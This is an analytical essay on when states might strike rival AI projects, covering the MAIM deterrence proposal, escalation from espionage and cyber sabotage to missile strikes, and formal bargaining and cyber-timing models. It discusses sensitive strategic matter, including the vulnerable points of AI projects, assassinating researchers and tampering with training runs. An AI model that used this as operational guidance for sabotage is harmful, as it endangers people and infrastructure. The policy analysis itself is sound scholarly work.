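# The timing of strikes on rival AI projects: windows of opportunity and vulnerability

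## What a strike on an AI project is and why its timing matters

A strike on an AI project is one state's attempt to disable an advanced AI project run by another state or by a company under that state's protection. The idea drew wide attention in March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. Sabotage here means deliberately disabling a project by any means, from covert cyberattack to missiles.

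Suppose a government's intelligence service reports, from fragmentary evidence, that a rival may be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, or even to superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The government can attack now, wait for better evidence and risk losing the chance to attack effectively, or accept that the rival will get there first and try to catch up or bargain. If it attacks a project that was going to fail anyway, it starts a conflict, perhaps a war, for nothing. But if it holds back and the project succeeds, the rival may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could prevail over anyone.

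Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that AI can confer such an advantage, since the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to below a disastrous level. They add that fear of such an advantage may be enough to prompt an attack. A government that believes its country's survival is at stake might accept even a risk of nuclear war. To reach that belief, it would have to think that the advantage is possible, that the rival is on course to get it, and that the rival would use it to crush others. Doubt about any of these points weakens the case for attack, as does a belief that the rival's lead would be temporary.

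### Prevention, preemption and two kinds of window

A preemptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the striker believes is about to come. An air force might bomb enemy airfields, for example, because the planes there are taking on fuel for a raid. A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent, as when an air force bombs a half-finished reactor because it might yield a weapon in five years.

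In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, the political scientist Jack Levy traces the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their state is in military decline relative to a rising adversary, and to their fear of the consequences. He expects the motive to vary with, among other things, how fast the state is declining, how large the gap will eventually be and how likely a later war is. In a later commentary, Levy distinguishes preventers, who want war in the short term, from preemptors, who do not want war but feel that they have no choice. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, Silverstone classes the arguments for attacking Iraq, Iran and North Korea as preventive because none of them was based on an imminent attack.

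By this test, a strike on an AI project is nearly always preventive, because a rival that is training a model has not yet launched an attack. The terms are less clear in the AI debate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, speak of "preemption" and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which Silverstone classes as preventive. They use the word because they expect states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. But the rival would be about to gain a capability, and the threatened state would still have to guess what the rival would do with it.

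Real preemption could also arise from a spiral that Jason Ross Arnold describes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A leading state expects its rival to attack once the rival learns how close the leader is to superintelligence, so the leader attacks first.

A window of opportunity is a period during which a state has good prospects for an attack, and after which it does not. If a state has a way into a rival's computer network and expects the rival to replace that network next spring, its window closes then. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan (2025) uses the phrase when she summarises, with some scepticism, the view that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could open windows for a disarming preventive strike.

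"Window of vulnerability" can mean a period in which a state is exposed to a rival's superior power. If a country's enemy fields a missile defence three years before the country does, the country has a three-year window of vulnerability. The term can also mean a period in which a project is exposed to attack, as when a company starts using a new data centre before fully securing it. In this second sense, the project's window of vulnerability is also the attacker's window of opportunity.

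### What an attack can destroy

An AI project consists of chips, electricity to run them, a supply of more chips, model weights, algorithms and staff. The chips and the data centres that house them are usually called compute.

AI projects depend on chips and power plants, which are at physical sites that an attacker can target. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier work needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. An attack can stop work at a data centre by wrecking the buildings or cutting off their electricity. The supply of new chips matters most afterwards, when the owner wants to rebuild. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that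 a powerful state could block the supply chain for months or years. Such a blockade would greatly prolong an otherwise short interruption.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and whoever holds them can copy them like any file. A missile that hits the data centre where a model runs destroys the copy stored there. If the owner keeps another copy elsewhere, the strike only delays them until they find enough chips to run it.

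Algorithms are even more durable, because they exist in code, in documents and in the memories of the people who devised them. Efficient algorithms also make the loss of hardware less damaging. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its January 2025 model, R1, with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American frontier models required. Its developers partly credited the design of their algorithms. A project with similarly efficient methods could resume on whatever chips survived the attack.

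In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists assassinating leading researchers among the things a frightened state might do. But killing a few researchers does not eliminate a method that several hundred people know. Delaney also describes how an attacker could undermine trust in models it cannot destroy. China might tamper with American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The United States would still have its models but would hesitate to trust them with the military work that a decisive advantage depends on.

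### The ladder of means

Strategists speak of an escalation ladder, on which each rung does more harm and carries more risk of war than the one below. Espionage is the lowest rung. It supplies evidence for a decision to strike, and sometimes the access that a later attack needs, without disabling anything itself. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that intelligence services need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, and that military cyber units need little to prepare attacks on its data centres. The next rung is covert cyber sabotage, which disrupts a project's work and may leave the owner unsure whether an enemy or a fault is to blame. Insiders whom a foreign service has recruited or coerced can help with either espionage or sabotage. Attacks on the supply of chips or power are higher up, followed by missile strikes.

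Delaney's list of possible strikes escalates further than most. It runs from cyberattacks through unattributed physical sabotage and assassination to conventional missiles, and then to two nuclear options, the second of which is a detonation high over the United States that would ruin electronics across the continent. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it.

Hendrycks regards missile strikes as unnecessary. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he says that a state could instead disable the power plant that serves a data centre. He therefore wants governments to keep data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one does not leave a population without electricity. He envisions a narrowly targeted attack, which depends on measures less severe than a missile strike still working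 when a government needs them.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a deterrence regime they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance and the prospect of sabotage discourages such bids. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, but Hendrycks and Khoja explain that under MAIM a state disrupts a project it perceives as an imminent threat, even though no one has attacked. The prospect of sabotage can therefore deter even if the victim would never learn who was responsible. They also ask less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, as it should hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

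The argument begins with the fear that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and that some of those weapons might undo nuclear deterrence. The most likely route to that position is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research and development and each generation designs the next. In an example Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues, a company such as OpenAI might replace some 200 human researchers with 100,000 artificial ones, each working at a hundred times human speed, and might reach superintelligence perhaps a year after the start. Rivals would have cause for alarm whether or not the leading state kept control of the superintelligence, since it could use the system against them if it did and everyone would be in danger if it didn't. Its assurances would not help much, because a rising state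 cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, a difficulty that theorists of war call the commitment problem.

Fear alone would not lead to sabotage if sabotage were hard, but Hendrycks and Khoja think it is easy. They cite exposed data centres, the fragile chip supply and what they call "remarkably lax" security at most AI laboratories. Fixing these weaknesses would take effort that companies would rather spend on racing their rivals. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that protection good enough to stop a superpower would take many years. He also doubted that a secret crash programme was possible, because satellites would show a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

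The original paper argues that MAIM is the default because rivals have strong motives and easy means, so they will behave this way whether or not anyone signs an agreement. It is less clear how much of this MAIM's proponents think already exists. The paper holds that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece that argues for the proposal, expects it to "become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China was thinking in these terms yet. The most defensible reading is that AI projects were already vulnerable in 2025, but that the claim that rivals intended to exploit this was a forecast.

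Delaney has tried to put numbers on the forecast. He takes the case of an American lead and breaks the argument into claims that must all hold:

- China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70%).
- Given that, China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- Given both, the United States backs down (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which is too low to call the outcome a default. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and he notes that the claims interact, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. He also separates the prediction that states will act this way from the recommendation that they should, and a reader can accept the first without the second.

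Patell and Guest report that published assessments of preventive conflict over AI "vary dramatically", with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a team at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the American military, at the low end. Rendall and colleagues see reasons for doubt, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Yet the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Critics of MAIM also question whether anyone could set a usable red line or observe a rival well enough to enforce it. Nobody has settled whether mutual sabotage would be stable or could stay short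 of nuclear war.

### Three clocks

While a government waits, three things change: its evidence improves, the target's defences improve, and the value of a hit falls.

Early evidence is ambiguous. In AI Frontiers, Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. A few more months of observation might correct the mistake. Waiting helps only if the signs appear before the breakthrough, and Arnold fears that fast progress could leave too little time between the two.

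Defences improve because a target that fears sabotage will harden its project, that is, make it more difficult to sabotage, through better cyber defence, dispersal or physical protection. Defences against cheap and deniable attacks improve first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better monitoring to make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If frontier projects also came to resist cyberattack, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Underground data centres and training spread over many sites might in time make missiles less effective too, though Delaney, who mentions both, adds that they would take a lot of time and money.

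A strike on an AI project becomes less useful over time because the project turns hardware and effort into things that can survive an attack. Destroying a data centre before a training run delays the model. After the run, the weights exist, copies may be anywhere, and the system may already be helping to design its successor. Eventually the project passes the point of futility, after which sabotage no longer delays it enough to be worthwhile. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies two assumptions behind any plan for such strikes. It does so while discussing an earlier plan, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a treaty whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The assumptions are that outsiders can detect and interrupt some level of progress, and that interrupting it would actually forestall smarter-than-human AI.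 The length of that stage is disputed. Abecassis has argued that a recursion might take days to weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

A little notation shows how the clocks combine. For a given means of attack, let *e* be the date at which the evidence first justifies using it, *d* the date at which defences defeat it, and *f* the point of futility. A well-founded strike by that means is possible only if

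$$e < \min(d, f)$$

and the window is then min(*d*, *f*) − *e* long. Take an invented case in which the evidence would justify a cyberattack in month 12, but the target's defences shut cyberattacks out in month 9 and the point of futility comes in month 15. The well-founded cyberattack never becomes available. In month 8 the government can still act cheaply on thin evidence, or it can wait and keep only its missiles. Those call for stronger proof, because a mistake with them costs more; if the proof arrives in month 14, one month remains in which to use them. A government that foresees all this in month 8 feels pressure to attack although nothing about the rival's project has changed.

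Much of what MAIM's supporters recommend would change these dates. Hendrycks and Khoja want transparency and verification, which would make *e* earlier, and they want states to avoid hardening that others could read as a drastic escalation, which would make *d* later. A rival that expects to be able to strike next year has less reason to strike this year. Delaney lists the opposite measures for anyone who would prefer the United States to race, namely hardening data centres in advance and investing in distributed training. Such defences might make an attack pointless once they are complete, but until then they give the rival a reason to strike before they are finished.

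Hardening also affects whether a state that is behind wants to attack. Delaney observes that China may feel no need to attack if it expects to follow closely, for instance by stealing American model weights well into an intelligence explosion, although with fewer chips it might fall behind even with the same models. Security that keeps out saboteurs tends to keep out thieves too, so hardening would block the easiest form of attack and, at about the same time, remove the lagging state's best reason for not attacking.

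## Bargaining theory: why a coming shift in power can make a state attack now

Window theory in political science holds that a state which expects to weaken relative to a rival is tempted to fight while its prospects are still good. Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) counts such windows among the main causes of war, and Levy had set out the motive in detail in 1987. Levy thinks the motive also depends on the chance of winning now with acceptable losses, which is why weak states rarely act on it. Because only relative decline matters, a state whose AI industry is growing quickly can still have this motive if its rival's is growing faster.

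Levy's best-documented examples come from Germany before 1914. Moltke, the chief of staff, said in 1912, "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better." A declining state can instead find allies or rebuild its own strength, but Levy suspects that great powers hesitate to entrust their long-term security to others, and rebuilding is slow. The less time a state has for these remedies, the stronger its incentive to attack. In a later article, Levy advises treating prevention as one of several motives for a war, since few wars have a single cause. Richard Ned Lebow asked in 1984 whether states really do attack when they have a window of opportunity, which is a question for the historical record.

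### Why rivals do not simply make a deal

Window theory explains why a declining state might want to fight, but it doesn't account for how the rival might respond. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 50 from war and the weaker 30. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

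In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that the central puzzle about war is why states fail to reach a bargain, since fighting destroys value and both sides should prefer some bargain to it. An explanation of war must show what stops them, and he found that the usual accounts of preventive war do not show this. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and promise more later.

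Fearon gives two main explanations for why states fight instead of bargaining. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, so each misjudges what the other would accept. Or they may know everything relevant but be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, which is the commitment problem. Fearon also allows that some prizes cannot be divided, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this is a commitment problem too. Two states that want an indivisible territory could draw lots for it, at the same odds war would give them, and avoid the destruction. They fight because the loser of the draw would not hand the territory over. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's main explanations to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

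Fearon's example is Russia in 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise moderation to avoid a war, but the promise would not have been credible, because once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy and Austria would have had to accept it.

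In this account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects an invasion. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. An Iraq that controlled much more of the world's oil would never have invaded the United States but could have extracted large concessions from it. A state that fears a rival's superintelligence could likewise attack without believing the rival plans a war.

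### Fearon's condition

In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 in each period, say a year. The rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize every year from then on. The rising state would win with probability *p*₁ this year and with a higher probability *p*₂ in any later year. War costs the declining state *c*, measured in units of one year's prize. The discount factor δ is the value today of next year's prize. The whole stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 if δ is 0.9.

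If the declining state fights now, it can expect

$$W_1 = \frac{1-p_1}{1-\delta} - c$$

If it waits a year and fights then, it can expect

$$W_2 = \frac{1-p_2}{1-\delta} - c$$

The rising state knows this, so next year it will concede just enough to make fighting no better than giving in. Peace from next year onwards is therefore worth exactly *W*₂ to the declining state. In the current year the rising state can concede at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. The best peace available is worth 1 + δ*W*₂, and the declining state attacks if

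$$W_1 > 1 + \delta W_2$$

Substituting the two expressions, multiplying by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition:

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2$$

The left side grows with the size of the coming shift in power, and the right side with the cost of war. The states in the model are rational, correctly informed and not greedy for conquest. The rising state would gladly promise more than *W*₂ for later years, but it will have no reason to keep that promise when those years arrive.

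Suppose δ is 0.9 and the two states are evenly matched today, so *p*₁ is 0.5. The table shows the cost of war above which the declining state does not attack.

| Rival's later chance of winning (*p*₂) | Cost that prevents an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | none needed |
| 0.56 | above 0.4 |
| 0.58 | above 2.2 |
| 0.60 | above 4 |
| 0.90 | above 4 |

The condition gives the wrong cost for the last row because it assumes that the rival's later demand, *p*₂ + *c*(1 − δ), is no more than the entire prize. Putting 0.9 into it gives a cost of 31, although the whole future prize is worth only 10. If the demand would exceed the prize, the declining state loses everything from next year on, and peace is worth only the 1 that it receives this year. War now is worth 5 − *c*, so any cost above 4 prevents an attack, however far the later balance shifts toward the rival.

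That ceiling depends on how much the losing state stands to lose. If leaders expect a dominant rival to destroy their state as well as take the disputed prize, peace is worth less than 1 to them, so they will accept a higher cost of war.

### Size and speed

If the rival rises only to 0.55, the declining state never attacks, even if war costs nothing, because one year's concession is enough to compensate it for the loss. A rise to 0.6 within a year can cause war at any cost below 4. If the same rise takes two years, stopping at 0.55 after the first, it causes no war, because the rival can make a new concession each year. Much of the disagreement about AI and war therefore depends on how fast power shifts. An intelligence recursion that transforms the balance of power within a year would leave little time for concessions, whereas a short lead or the rapid spread of AI methods would keep the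 shift small.

Powell generalises the result. Let *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) be what the rising and the declining state could each secure by fighting at time *t*, and let *B* be the value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining breaks down when

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

The left side is how much stronger the rising state becomes in one period, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. Powell finds the same mechanism in studies of coups and prolonged civil wars, where a faction that is strong today uses force because it cannot trust a weaker faction to keep making concessions after the balance of power shifts.

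Powell's version of preventive war also removes a possible objection to Fearon's. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the demands, so it keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Powell lets the declining state make the offers, and it still attacks if the shift in power is large enough. For very patient states, if war destroys 10% of what is at stake, war occurs when the rival's chance of winning would rise by more than about 11 percentage points. If war destroys 20%, the threshold is 25 points.

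Waiting can itself bring about such a shift. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a fair duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Powell points out that a state that chooses to talk gives the other side the advantage of striking first. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes war, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. Sabotage could raise a similar problem, though. If a government negotiates for six months while the target strengthens its project's defences, the government's bargaining position weakens as those defences improve.

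Concessions can have the same effect when they give up a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Compute is also a source of power, so a lagging state that agreed to give up some of its chips would be weaker at the next negotiation.

Fearon later studied bargains of this kind formally. Powell reports that Fearon found the two sides avoid war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, because they can keep adjusting. War becomes possible when a small concession produces a jump, for example when the territory given up includes a mountain pass that controls an invasion route. Powell adds that the jump has to be fairly large if war stays costly. An AI capability threshold could have the same effect, but only if the systems just above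 it were far more useful in war than those just below.

Large shifts in power do not always produce wars, and Fearon does not claim that they do. He thinks the preventive motive, combined with other causes, made Berlin more willing to risk war in 1914. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. On that view, a government can use the theory to recognize when the danger is higher, but not to predict that an attack is coming.

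Both models imply that a rising state keeps the peace, because it will be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that some weak but rising states have started wars, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War. A leading AI power might therefore attack too, though it would need a reason not included in Fearon's model, such as expecting that its rival is about to strike.

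### When nobody knows whether the rival is arming

Fearon and Powell assume that everyone can see the shift coming, but Debs and Monteiro (2014) drop that assumption in *Known Unknowns*. They observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state chooses to make, rather than from economic growth that happens anyway. If a rival could see the investment perfectly, it could deter it by threatening to attack. There would then be peace, even if the shift would have been large enough to cause a war.

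When a state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, its adversary may strike without conclusive evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has a secret AI programme, and its spies find no sign of one. If they would have detected a real programme 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. If they would have detected it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 26%. Suppose also that the government would lose 4 units of value if the rival succeeded, and 0.5 by launching a strike that is sure to work. It is better off striking whenever the chance of a programme exceeds 12.5%, so a government with poor intelligence attacks even after finding nothing, and about three times out of four the rival it hits has no programme.

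The initial 30% would not stay fixed either. A rival that expects to escape detection has more reason to start a programme, and one that expects to be attacked anyway gains less by abstaining. Better detection weakens both incentives. This strengthens the case for the transparency that Hendrycks and Khoja want as part of MAIM, since in Debs and Monteiro's account the threat of attack keeps the peace only when the threatened state can show that it is complying.

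AI only partly fits Debs and Monteiro's distinction. Companies build data centres largely to make money, so part of the shift in power would come from economic growth, which Debs and Monteiro set aside. A state can cancel a weapons programme to avoid an attack without giving up much else, but cancelling frontier AI would also mean giving up commercial gains. A threat of sabotage would have to outweigh those gains.

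### A strike that only buys time

In Fearon's model, the winner of a war keeps the prize for good. An attack on a data centre is much less final, because the owner can rebuild. Suppose the declining state now receives half the prize each year and expects only a tenth from next year on. It can strike once, with certain success, and δ is again 0.9. A strike that stops the rival's project for ever is worth 3.6 times the annual prize to the declining state. A strike that delays the project by three years is worth about 0.98 times the annual prize, and one that delays it by a year is worth 0.36 times.

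A bargain is also easier to reach when a strike would cause only a short delay. The rival could hand over its own half of this year's prize, worth 0.5, and the declining state would prefer that to a one-year delay even if the strike itself involved no losses. Because the transfer is immediate, the declining state doesn't have to trust a promise about the future. To make up for a three-year delay, the rival would have to add something later, and the commitment problem returns unless the declining state's losses from the strike itself are at least 0.48. A strike that only delays the rival can be a bad choice even for a state that expects to lose most of what it has.

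A one-year delay would be worth much more to a government that could use the year to catch up or to get a verifiable agreement on AI. Being able to strike again would also add value, although the target would learn from each attempt what to protect. Separate models address whether to use an expiring means of attack now or save it for later.

Limited strikes may nevertheless be easier to choose than war. Levy notes that a limited preventive attack carries fewer risks and may be more common among leaders who do not regard war as inevitable. But if the target retaliates, the attacker may end up fighting a war and only delay the shift in power.

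### When the target has nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons greatly increase what an attacker stands to lose. In the same example, suppose the attacker would lose 100 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of the whole disputed future. A strike that delays the rival by three years is then no longer worthwhile if it carries even a 1% risk of nuclear war. A strike that ended the rival's project permanently could justify a risk of up to 3.6%, before counting any other losses. Powell's condition also implies that if two evenly matched states would destroy a third or more of what they are fighting over, no shift in power is large enough to make war worthwhile.

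The record of the Cold War is broadly consistent with this. Levy cites Richard Betts's judgement that the likelihood of preventive war was "close to zero" for most of the nuclear age, while preemption remained considerably more likely. Leaders did consider preventive war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might become so great that the United States would have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment available. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work, and Powell treats the burden of paying for it indefinitely as a separate route to war. A state that could keep up in an AI race only at ruinous expense would face a similar choice.

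Nuclear weapons may also limit how far power can shift. Fearon has a chapter on this in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and Perry World House. According to the editors' summary, he argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear adversary or a perfect defence against a nuclear attack. Both tasks are extremely complex, nobody can test them under real conditions, and the adversary can respond with decoys, randomised movements or other ways of delivering its weapons. Even a state with huge economic and conventional advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

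If he is right, *p*₂ can't rise very far where survival is at stake, and the strongest reason for a preventive attack disappears. His earlier theory suggests that some motive would remain, because a state that is safe from invasion can still lose bargaining power over trade, territory or allies. But a government seems to have little reason to run a serious risk of nuclear war to protect those.

Leaders might still attack out of mistaken fear, as Karl Mueller stresses in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes its deterrent is about to be neutralised. Fearon's technical argument can prevent a war only if the people who might order one believe it.

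### Can the leading state promise restraint?

Fearon's model suggests that a rising state can make itself safer by giving away some of its new strength before it becomes dominant. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which reduced those others' incentive to attack. A leading AI power could do something similar by sharing technology, which Mueller lists among possible inducements. But the leader would then give up part of the advantage it is racing to obtain.

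Patell and Guest examine a less demanding policy that they call restraint, in which the United States would keep its lead but demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries' survival. They see two obstacles to making this believable. First, a state's behavior under today's constraints is weak evidence of how it would behave without them, since a penalty that matters to it now might be trivial once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Second, governments and their aims change. Adversaries cannot tell from one president's sincere promise what a successor would want, or what the same president would want once dominance was within reach.

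This badly weakens the ordinary ways of making a promise credible. A government can stake its reputation on a public pledge of restraint, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish a dominant United States.

A large up-front payment works no better. In many disputes such a payment is informative because only a sincere state would make it, but here an aggressive state gains more from being left alone than a restrained one does. If undisturbed progress is worth 10 to a state that plans to dominate others and 3 to one that does not, only the first would send a signal that costs 4. An aggressive leader would pay, wait and then exploit its position. Patell and Guest find the same flaw in costs that a state incurs over time whatever it does.

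They are more hopeful about costs that a state can recover by keeping its commitment. The United States might place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment. This would give even an aggressive government a material reason for restraint, provided that the assets were worth more than the gains from dominance. But those gains might be so large that no politically acceptable deposit would match them.

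The most ambitious proposal is to build American AI systems that lack the capabilities needed to overpower another state, or that refuse to use them for that purpose. A developer could write respect for sovereignty into the model specification, the document that defines how a system should behave. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and an adversary would need to verify both that the known systems had these limits and that no secret system lacked them. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Locking a refusal into every later generation could leave developers unable to correct a system whose goals had gone wrong.

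Fearon's model shows that restraint can prevent an attack without reassuring an adversary completely, so these objections are not decisive. In the earlier example, the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by 2, war now is worth 3 to it and peace without any guarantee is worth 1, so it attacks. If the rising state could guarantee it just over 22% of the prize in every later year, the declining state would keep the peace. A promise of half the prize would also suffice if the declining state thought there was at least a 45% chance that the rival would keep the promise, and expected nothing otherwise. Patell and Guest argue similarly that an adversary that already has doubts about American dominance needs only enough reassurance to keep it from attacking.

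The 45% figure comes from a model in which states care only about average outcomes. A real government facing a better-than-even chance of losing everything might well prefer to fight, and Levy notes that states tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Partial reassurance is more promising when the feared loss is limited, or when the adversary expects to catch up within a few years, since the promise then has to last only that long.

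Restraint also takes time to arrange. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible hardware controls, which could stop chips from running certain kinds of AI system, might take several years to develop. An adversary that expects its window of opportunity to close next year would have to rely on measures that already exist, such as public pledges and regular diplomacy. Patell and Guest think sustained diplomacy could help the United States judge whether others believe its commitments. But they concede that it might learn its assurances had failed only when it was too late to prevent an attack.

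## Timing models: when to use a means of attack that may expire

In the bargaining models, a state that decides to fight can do so whenever it likes, but many ways of disabling an AI project may not stay available. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a data centre's software only until someone repairs it, and an attack may reveal the flaw to the owner. The attacker can use its access now, or save it for a more important occasion and risk losing it before then.

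*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a small mathematical model of when to use a means of attack that may expire. The model is adapted from Axelrod's 1979 work on the timing of surprise. The paper compares the attacker to someone who controls a double agent and may benefit from saving him for an important deception, although the enemy may unmask him first. The model covers both espionage and sabotage, and the attacker's access may come through a person inside the organisation rather than through code.

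### Stealth and persistence

Each year, the attacker in the model sees what it would gain by striking now, which Axelrod and Iliev call the stakes. It knows how likely high and low stakes are in general, but not what next year's stakes will be. The weapon's persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it now. Its stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it now.

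Stealth in this sense doesn't require secrecy. Axelrod and Iliev note that targets often discovered Chinese cyber espionage, yet it continued because many of them had not fixed even well-known flaws. Both probabilities therefore depend on the target as well as the weapon.

The figures available to Axelrod and Iliev suggested that an unused weapon could last a long time. Attacks through zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, lasted 312 days on average. Over three years, other people rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which would put persistence close to 1. If AI speeds up the discovery and repair of flaws, these estimates of how long an exploit lasts are too high for a well-defended AI project today.

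### The rule for attacking

Let *V* be the value of holding the weapon at the start of a year, before the attacker knows that year's stakes. Let *w* be the discount factor, as δ was in Fearon's model. An attacker that strikes at stakes *s* gains *s* at once and has a chance *S* of still holding the weapon next year, so striking is worth *s* + *wSV*. Waiting is worth *wPV*. The attacker should strike when

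$$s \ge wV(P-S)$$

The right side is the expected loss from using the weapon, which is the added risk of losing it times what it would be worth next year. If using the weapon adds no risk, *P* equals *S* and the attacker should strike at every opportunity.

To find *V*, suppose the attacker strikes whenever the stakes reach a threshold *T*. Let *q* be the chance that they do so in any one year, and *G* the average stakes in such years. Then

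$$V = q(G + wSV) + (1-q)wPV$$

and solving for *V* gives

$$V = \frac{qG}{1-wP+qw(P-S)}$$

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest.

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with *w* at 0.9 and *S* at 0.1. Against a target that repairs its systems slowly, so that *P* is 0.95, thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 give values of about 4.58, 4.74 and 4.58, so the attacker waits for stakes of at least 4. The rule gives the same threshold, since 0.9 × 4.74 × 0.85 is about 3.6 and 4 is the lowest stake above that. If the target speeds up its repairs and *P* falls to 0.5, the best threshold drops to 2 and *V* to about 3.92. An attacker that still has its weapon then strikes in five years out of six, instead of one in two.

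| Persistence | Stakes at which the attacker strikes | Chance of a strike in a year |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.39 | 1 (always) | 100% |
| 0.39 to 0.65 | 2 | 83% |
| 0.65 to 0.86 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.86 to 0.99 | 4 | 50% |

A rival that is patching faster therefore gives an attacker reason to use its weapon earlier. An attacker that didn't notice the change and kept waiting for stakes of 4 would lose the weapon before using it about a third of the time, compared with about 5% before the change. Governments cannot measure persistence precisely, and an error of 0.2 is enough to shift the best threshold by one step.

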